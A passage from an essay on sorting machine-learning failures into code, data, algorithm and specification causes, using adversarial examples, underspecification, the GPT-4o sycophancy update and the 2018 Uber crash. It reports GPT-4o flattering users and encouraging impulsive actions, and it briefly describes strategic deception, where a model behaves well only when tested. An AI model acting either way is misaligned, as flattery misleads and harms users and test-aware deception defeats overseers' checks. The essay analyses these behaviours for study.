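| Altered pictures, each class always moved to the same wrong class | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10 percent. The last row is the strictest test because images that look like dogs are consistently labeled as cats. A network that had learned only from what people can see would have classified real dogs as cats.

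In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that a robust network used. A network trained on them in the ordinary way was fairly accurate on both ordinary and altered test pictures. This result meets the retraining test for a data deficiency, so the original data count as a cause of the failure. But the original pictures had no missing cases or wrong labels that would explain the result, and their fragile features do predict the answer. The original pictures are deficient only if the specification requires robustness as well as accuracy.

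The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters reproduced the relabelling results and that no attempt to reproduce the paper's experiments failed. One of the two, Goh, found that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version that assigned new classes at random (*Robust Feature Leakage*, 2019). He found no sign of this in the version that relabelled every image in a class with the same wrong class.

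Nakkiran (2019) objected in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples involve no useful features. He made a set that exploited quirks of one network's weights. It fooled that network 98.6 percent of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for standard examples. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his examples, a network trained on them classified only 2.5 percent of ordinary pictures correctly.

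Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, in which a network had to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones. He gave 10 percent of the training pictures the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9, but a network trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. Using correct labels or stopping the training early would have prevented this.

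In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers reply that they never meant to exclude such cases. They claim that correcting a model's quirks will not be enough while the model also relies on fragile features. Both kinds of adversarial example exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates those that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular set of weights.

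### Too little data

A network may also need many more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Suppose each picture consists of a million numbers. Pictures in one class follow a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, pictures in the other follow the reverse pattern, and random noise with a standard deviation of 10 obscures both patterns.

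A learner can use a single labelled picture as its weights *w*ᵢ and classify a new picture by the sign of Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The noise differs from picture to picture, so it largely cancels out over a million numbers. For a new picture of the same class, the score averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 100,000, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

An attacker who can change every number by ε can lower the score by ε × Σ|*w*ᵢ|. The weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 8, so a change of 0.12 brings a typical score down to zero. If the learner averages 100 labelled pictures instead, the noise in each weight falls to 1 and the average size of a weight to about 1.2, so the attacker needs a change of about 0.86.

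For pictures with *d* numbers, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly in proportion to ε²√*d*, while one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better on this task. They also trained a network on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. It classified nearly all the altered training pictures correctly but only 47 percent of altered test pictures, compared with about 87 percent of ordinary ones. One would expect too little data to produce such a gap between training and test accuracy.

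The amount of data a robust model needs depends on the task and the kind of data. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split a model's error under attack into its ordinary error and how often its answer changes when the input changes slightly. Developers can measure and reduce the second part without labels, so they may be able to improve robustness with cheap, unlabelled pictures. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, proved for simple tasks that extra data can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard models.

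### Computational barriers

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubt that data are the main obstacle to robustness. They prove that, under standard assumptions about the data, relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists. However, their method may have to compare exponentially many candidates, so the obstacle could be computing time.

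They constructed a task to show that this can happen. A simple linear classifier learns it quickly, and a few examples would be enough to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find one. This broad class of algorithms learns only from averages over the data, as most common training methods do. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions. The model class contains a good model, and the whole shortfall is optimisation error.

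The task is artificial, and the proof does not show that recognising pedestrians resembles it. People recognise objects fairly robustly, which suggests that robust classifiers exist for photographs but gives little evidence of how hard they are to learn. Ordinary training on Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilt pictures produced a fairly robust network, which also weakens the case for a barrier in practice, but the researchers needed a robust network to rebuild the pictures.

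### Features that share neurons

More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. A layer with 512 neurons can represent more than 512 features if each feature corresponds to a direction, or pattern of activity across the neurons, and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap does little harm when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together.

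If *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and **v**ᵢ its direction, scaled to length 1, the network's reading of feature *j* is

*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(**v**ⱼ · **v**ᵢ),

where the sum covers all the other features. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with "pedestrian" by 0.05. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the reading for "pedestrian", but raising all 100 adds 0.5. The change would look like noise to a person, because the features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

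Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of superposition, which means representing more features than they have neurons. In small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 neurons, making each feature rarer in the data increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to fool. Training on adversarial examples reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In ResNet18, an image network, more robust versions appeared to have less superposition, judging by how well a second network could reconstruct their internal activity from a few features at a time. They could not show that superposition causes the vulnerability in ResNet18, because nobody had a way to change superposition directly in a real network.

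Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the most effective change to an input from the overlaps between features alone. In small artificial networks, the changes found by an attack program had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the prediction, where 1 is identical and random changes score about 0. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5 to 98 percent as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Image classifiers that they had deliberately narrowed also showed the predicted structure.

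Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that a formula for an attack does not by itself show that superposition is the cause. If superposition does explain the vulnerability, a wider layer might reduce it, which would point to an algorithmic limit. But the data also matter, because correlations between features influence which directions overlap.

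### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Attackers can still generate adversarial examples reliably, according to Stevinson and colleagues. The 2025 verification competition offers some of the firmest recent figures for image networks, because proofs give a lower bound on the share of problems where a network is robust and counterexamples give an upper bound. The winning verifier's results imply that local robustness holds for between 68.5 and 81 percent of the TinyImageNet problems and between 50 and 85.5 percent of the CIFAR-100 problems. Both sets leave out the easiest cases, so the shares for ordinary images may be higher.

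The same verifier found counterexamples for 60 percent of the properties of the competition's sentence filters. Each counterexample is a list of numbers, but there may be no sentence that produces it. As with Sheatsley's network data, somebody has to check whether an attacker could submit such an input.

Local robustness is harder to define for text than for images. Brightening every pixel slightly doesn't change what a picture shows, but deleting one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as with the "not" in "do not stop". A language model that had to give the same answer after any one-word change would be too invariant, like the certified digit classifier. BEAVER's bounds avoid this problem because each covers one exact prompt, but an attacker can rewrite the prompt. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on searching for successful attacks.

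## Assigning a failure to a cause

The same symptom can have very different causes. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) lists common symptoms of faulty networks with their possible causes. If accuracy does not rise during training, for example, the data may be unsuitable, the step size may be far too large or too small, or the network may have the wrong activation functions. A developer cannot determine which of these to repair from the accuracy figures alone.

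Developers can sometimes find the cause of a failure with an intervention test. They change the code, the data or the algorithm while keeping the other two fixed, then measure the failure again, as in the retraining tests for data deficiencies and algorithmic limits. If the failure goes away, they have found a way to repair it.

A repair can succeed without reversing the original fault. Suppose a loading program attaches wrong labels to 5 percent of the pictures at random. Doubling the number of pictures may reduce the misses, because the correct labels outweigh the random errors more reliably in a larger set. The test would then indicate that the data caused the failure, although the fault is in the code.

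Training is also random. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times with the same code and photographs, changing only the seed of the random-number generator. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

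A developer who compares one run before a repair with one run after it would typically see a difference of about 3.4 points (√2 × 2.4) on the pixelated pictures even if the repair did nothing. With ten runs on each side, this chance difference shrinks to about 1.1 points. The most important failures often occur in unusual conditions like these, where results vary most between runs.

### Sharing credit between causes

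Causes can also interact. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 12 percent of people at night. Its developers find that a program turns very dark pixels completely black, and that the training set has few night pictures. Correcting the program alone reduces the misses to 9 percent. Adding night pictures alone reduces them to 7 percent, and doing both reduces them to 2 percent.

The two repairs gain 3 and 5 points when made separately but 10 when made together, because the new pictures help more once the program stops erasing their darkest parts. The credit each repair gets therefore depends on which one the developers make first.

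| Order of repair | Credit to code | Credit to data |
|---|---|---|
| Code first (12 to 9 to 2 percent) | 3 points | 7 points |
| Data first (12 to 7 to 2 percent) | 5 points | 5 points |
| Average of the two orders | 4 points | 6 points |

Averaging over every possible order gives the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It splits the extra 2 points equally between code and data. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing about the detector requires it. For a team that can make only one repair, the separate gains of 3 and 5 points are more useful than the averages.

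The number of training runs this method needs grows quickly with the number of possible causes. If the code, data and algorithm are all in question, there are eight combinations, and training each one ten times takes 80 runs. Developers of a large model seldom have the budget for that many.

The remaining 2 percent miss rate may come from an algorithmic limit or irreducible error. To find out, the developers can keep the corrected code and data and train other networks, or train the same network in other ways. If one of the resulting networks misses only 1.2 percent of pedestrians, at least 0.8 points came from an algorithmic limit. The test must include enough pedestrians to measure such a small gap. With 10,000 pedestrians, the standard error of a 2 percent miss rate is 0.14 points.

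If no other network does better, the developers can show the missed pictures to several people. If people reliably find the pedestrians, the pictures contain enough information and the error is reducible. If people cannot find them either, the error may be irreducible, but a network can use patterns that people do not notice. Adding an infrared camera might reduce the misses in either case, so it would not show whether the error is irreducible. The developers should also check whether more night pictures still help, because part of the 2 percent may come from a shortage of data.

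### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The term describes the training process, so it can apply even when the product has a complete written specification.

One example is a model of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people an infected person infects each day at the start, and *D* the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day. This rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and *D* is 2, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well.

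The two pairs forecast very different peaks. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* = β*D*, which is 30 percent for the first pair and 4.5 percent for the second. A fitting program can return either pair, depending on its starting value of *D*. The code is correct, the early counts are accurate, and the equations describe this simulated epidemic exactly.

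The 50 image classifiers show the same problem in deep networks. On average, a pair of them disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary test photographs, but on 51 percent of those from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in pictures of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. In another experiment, they trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are. All had similar accuracy, but they differed widely in how closely they linked occupations with gender. The correlation between a model's associations and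 US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Retraining a model without any repair helps identify underspecification. If a misleading correlation in the data makes the wrong rule the best one for the held-out test, as age did in the Covid-19 scans, every retrained model should tend to make the same mistake. If the training process is underspecified, some retrained models will make the mistake and others will not.

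The intervention test supports more than one cause here. Adding pictures from the new camera would probably make the retinal models more alike, which suggests a data deficiency. A training method that favoured models insensitive to the type of camera could do the same, which suggests an algorithmic limit. A different seed might also remove the failure, although it changes neither the data nor the method. Recording both causes is more accurate, since several rules fit the data and the training method picks one arbitrarily.

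### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update and why it released it.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

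For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. The honest answer still leads by 0.2 if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 if both are added. Testing each new signal separately would therefore find no problem, and removing either one after both were added would put the honest answer back in the lead.

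OpenAI restored the previous version within days, and the behaviour went away. This was an intervention test of the whole update, so it could not show how much each change had contributed. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a code defect. The reward signals are part of the training method, but users' ratings are also data, and they can favour agreeable answers over good ones. The failure therefore fits the training-method and data classes about equally well.

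The company's checks also failed. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

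Asking users whether they liked the answers was closer to validation, but it measured immediate approval. Someone who wants reassurance about a bad decision may give a thumbs-up to advice that harms them. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the metrics look good.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a street outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

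The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The table shows some of the changes in its classification.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
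| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. The software could sometimes predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

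The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was only about 20 metres from the pedestrian. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. At its speed, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. It was nearly 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash.

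Several changes might have saved her. Uber's system switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

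After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the delay. In a simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman correctly and braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But that version included many changes, so the simulation does not show which of them were necessary.

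The three classes describe only part of this failure. The changing classifications may have come from too few training pictures of people pushing bicycles, or from a limit of the network. Discarding her earlier positions was a design error rather than a code defect, because the software did what its designers intended, but the design was wrong for a street where people cross between junctions. Uber knew that people crossed this way. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

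The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. A classification of faults in software and training data leaves out these causes, even though better supervision might have prevented this death without any change to the software.

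### Rival classifications

Car engineers instead divide failures by whether a part malfunctioned. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which a part of the car does not work as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448, covers systems that are dangerous even when nothing has malfunctioned. The cause may be an insufficient specification or insufficient performance by an electronic part. Uber's design is a good example of the second kind of failure, since the software worked as designed but did not account for jaywalkers.

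*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 treats such insufficiencies separately from faults because they need different remedies. The drawback is that engineers have to keep two sets of safety documents consistent. The standard also calls for turning an acceptable risk for the whole car into performance targets for its parts, but gives little guidance on how. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

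"Insufficient performance" is too broad a category for someone who has to repair a network, because it covers both poor data and an inadequate algorithm. The line between specification and data failures can also move during development. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) considers a car that cannot predict what pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles will do. The specification never mentioned hidden areas. Once engineers add them, another standard, ISO/PAS 8800, translates the new requirement into a requirement for labelled hidden areas in the training data. If the data still lack them, the same failure is then classed as a data deficiency.

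*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) divides the weaknesses of language models into inherent issues, attacks and unintended bugs. This separates attacks from other causes, which a scheme with a single category for data deficiencies does not. That category includes both a poisoned training set and a carelessly labelled one, although only the poisoned set calls for a search for an intruder.

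The category of unintended bugs is less helpful because it groups failures that need different repairs. It includes both biased answers learned from biased data and a defect in a software library that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Huang and colleagues say that inherent issues can improve with more data or new training methods, so the category of inherent issues also combines data deficiencies with algorithmic limits.

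Hollander separates specification bugs, where the requirement itself is at fault, from implementation bugs, where the requirement was clear but the system did not learn to meet it. For example, a medical model might miss a rare disease that was absent from its training data. Developers can use this distinction to decide whether to rewrite the requirement, but they still have to find out whether the code, data or algorithm caused an implementation bug.

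Hollander adds strategic deception, in which a system adapts its behaviour to how people test it. This would undermine the intervention test, since a failure might disappear after retraining only because the model had learned to behave well when tested. He suggests looking for early signs of deception in versions of the model saved at different stages of training, but he is much less confident that ordinary engineering methods can deal with it.

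The table applies these schemes to five faults of the pedestrian detector. Some of the placements are debatable.

| Fault | Three-way scheme | ISO standards | Huang and colleagues | Hollander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's software reverses the colours | Code defect | Malfunction | Unintended bug | Implementation bug |
| Labellers ignored people under umbrellas | Data deficiency | Insufficient performance | Unintended bug | Implementation bug |
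| A single picture cannot show speed | Algorithmic limit | Insufficient performance | Inherent issue | Implementation bug |
| An intruder poisoned the training pictures | Data deficiency | No separate class | Attack | No separate class |
| The requirements omit wheelchair users | No class | Insufficient specification | No clear class | Specification bug |

Two schemes from 2026 sort failures by where they arise and how easily people notice them. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) covers gateways, which are programs that pass requests from an application to several companies' language models. It assigns each failure to one of five layers, from the network connection to cost control, and labels it loud or silent.

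In one silent failure, two processes read the same conversation history, each added a turn, and the second to finish overwrote the first one's turn. The model then answered without part of the conversation, while every request reported success. A developer who looked only at the answers might have blamed the model. The scheme directs attention to the right layer, but its layer for the model's own behaviour has no entries, so it does not help separate failures caused by data from those caused by algorithms. The catalogue contains only five failures.

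In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorts failures into six classes, including infrastructure, faulty evaluation and changes in a model's behaviour. Bajaj also labels each failure by whether people notice it immediately, after a delay, or only through an audit or complaint (a "silent" failure). Of 36 publicly documented incidents, 53 percent were silent. The true share could be quite different, because undiscovered silent failures can't be documented.

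One of Bajaj's cases is a code defect in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. The code should have computed a separate correction for each token, but it used the average for the whole answer. If two tokens needed corrections of 0.5 and 1.5, both would have received 1. The training loss still fell, and a contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with a published description of the method. A team needs to label this failure both as a code defect, so that it corrects the calculation, and as silent, so that it improves its monitoring.

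### A fourth class

The wheelchair example gives a practical reason to add specification defects as a fourth class. If developers record the failure as a data deficiency, they will collect pictures of wheelchair users and may leave the written requirement unchanged. If they record a specification defect, the problem goes to the people responsible for the specification.

Grossmann and colleagues distinguish a system's intended purpose, which people have stated explicitly, from its aimed purpose, which is what they expect of it, often vaguely. Even correct code, complete data and a perfect learning algorithm cannot close a gap between the two if all three serve the intended purpose.

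The intervention test counts against the fourth class. Suppose the car maker adds wheelchair users to the specification and retrains the detector with the same code, data and algorithm. The detector will still miss them, because correcting the specification does not change the weights. Adding pictures of wheelchair users to the training data would change its behaviour whether or not the specification was corrected. If the car maker divided credit for the repair as before, the specification would get none. The faulty specification helps to explain why the pictures were missing, so it is a cause of the data deficiency rather than an alternative to it.

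A fourth class, missing requirements, could also absorb the others. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) proposes developing the requirements for the data, the model and the whole system together, and using failures to explore alternative requirements. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but after almost any failure, somebody can think of a requirement that would have prevented it. The missing umbrella labels could be reclassified as a missing rule for labellers, and a coding mistake as a missing rule for programmers.

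A narrower definition would avoid this by counting a failure as a specification defect only if the system met its written requirements. The umbrella failures would not count, because the requirements covered everyone who stood or walked. GPT-4o's sycophancy would not count either, because the Model Spec discouraged it. The Uber crash shows that the classification can depend on which document engineers consult. The software that predicted paths followed its design, but any requirement for the whole car to avoid people in the road would have covered the woman.

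The fourth class is therefore worth having, provided that a failure can belong to it and to another class at once. Engineers can ask whether the behaviour broke a written requirement, and separately which change to the code, data or algorithm would correct it. Better data would probably correct both the umbrella and wheelchair failures, but the wheelchair failure also requires somebody to rewrite the specification.
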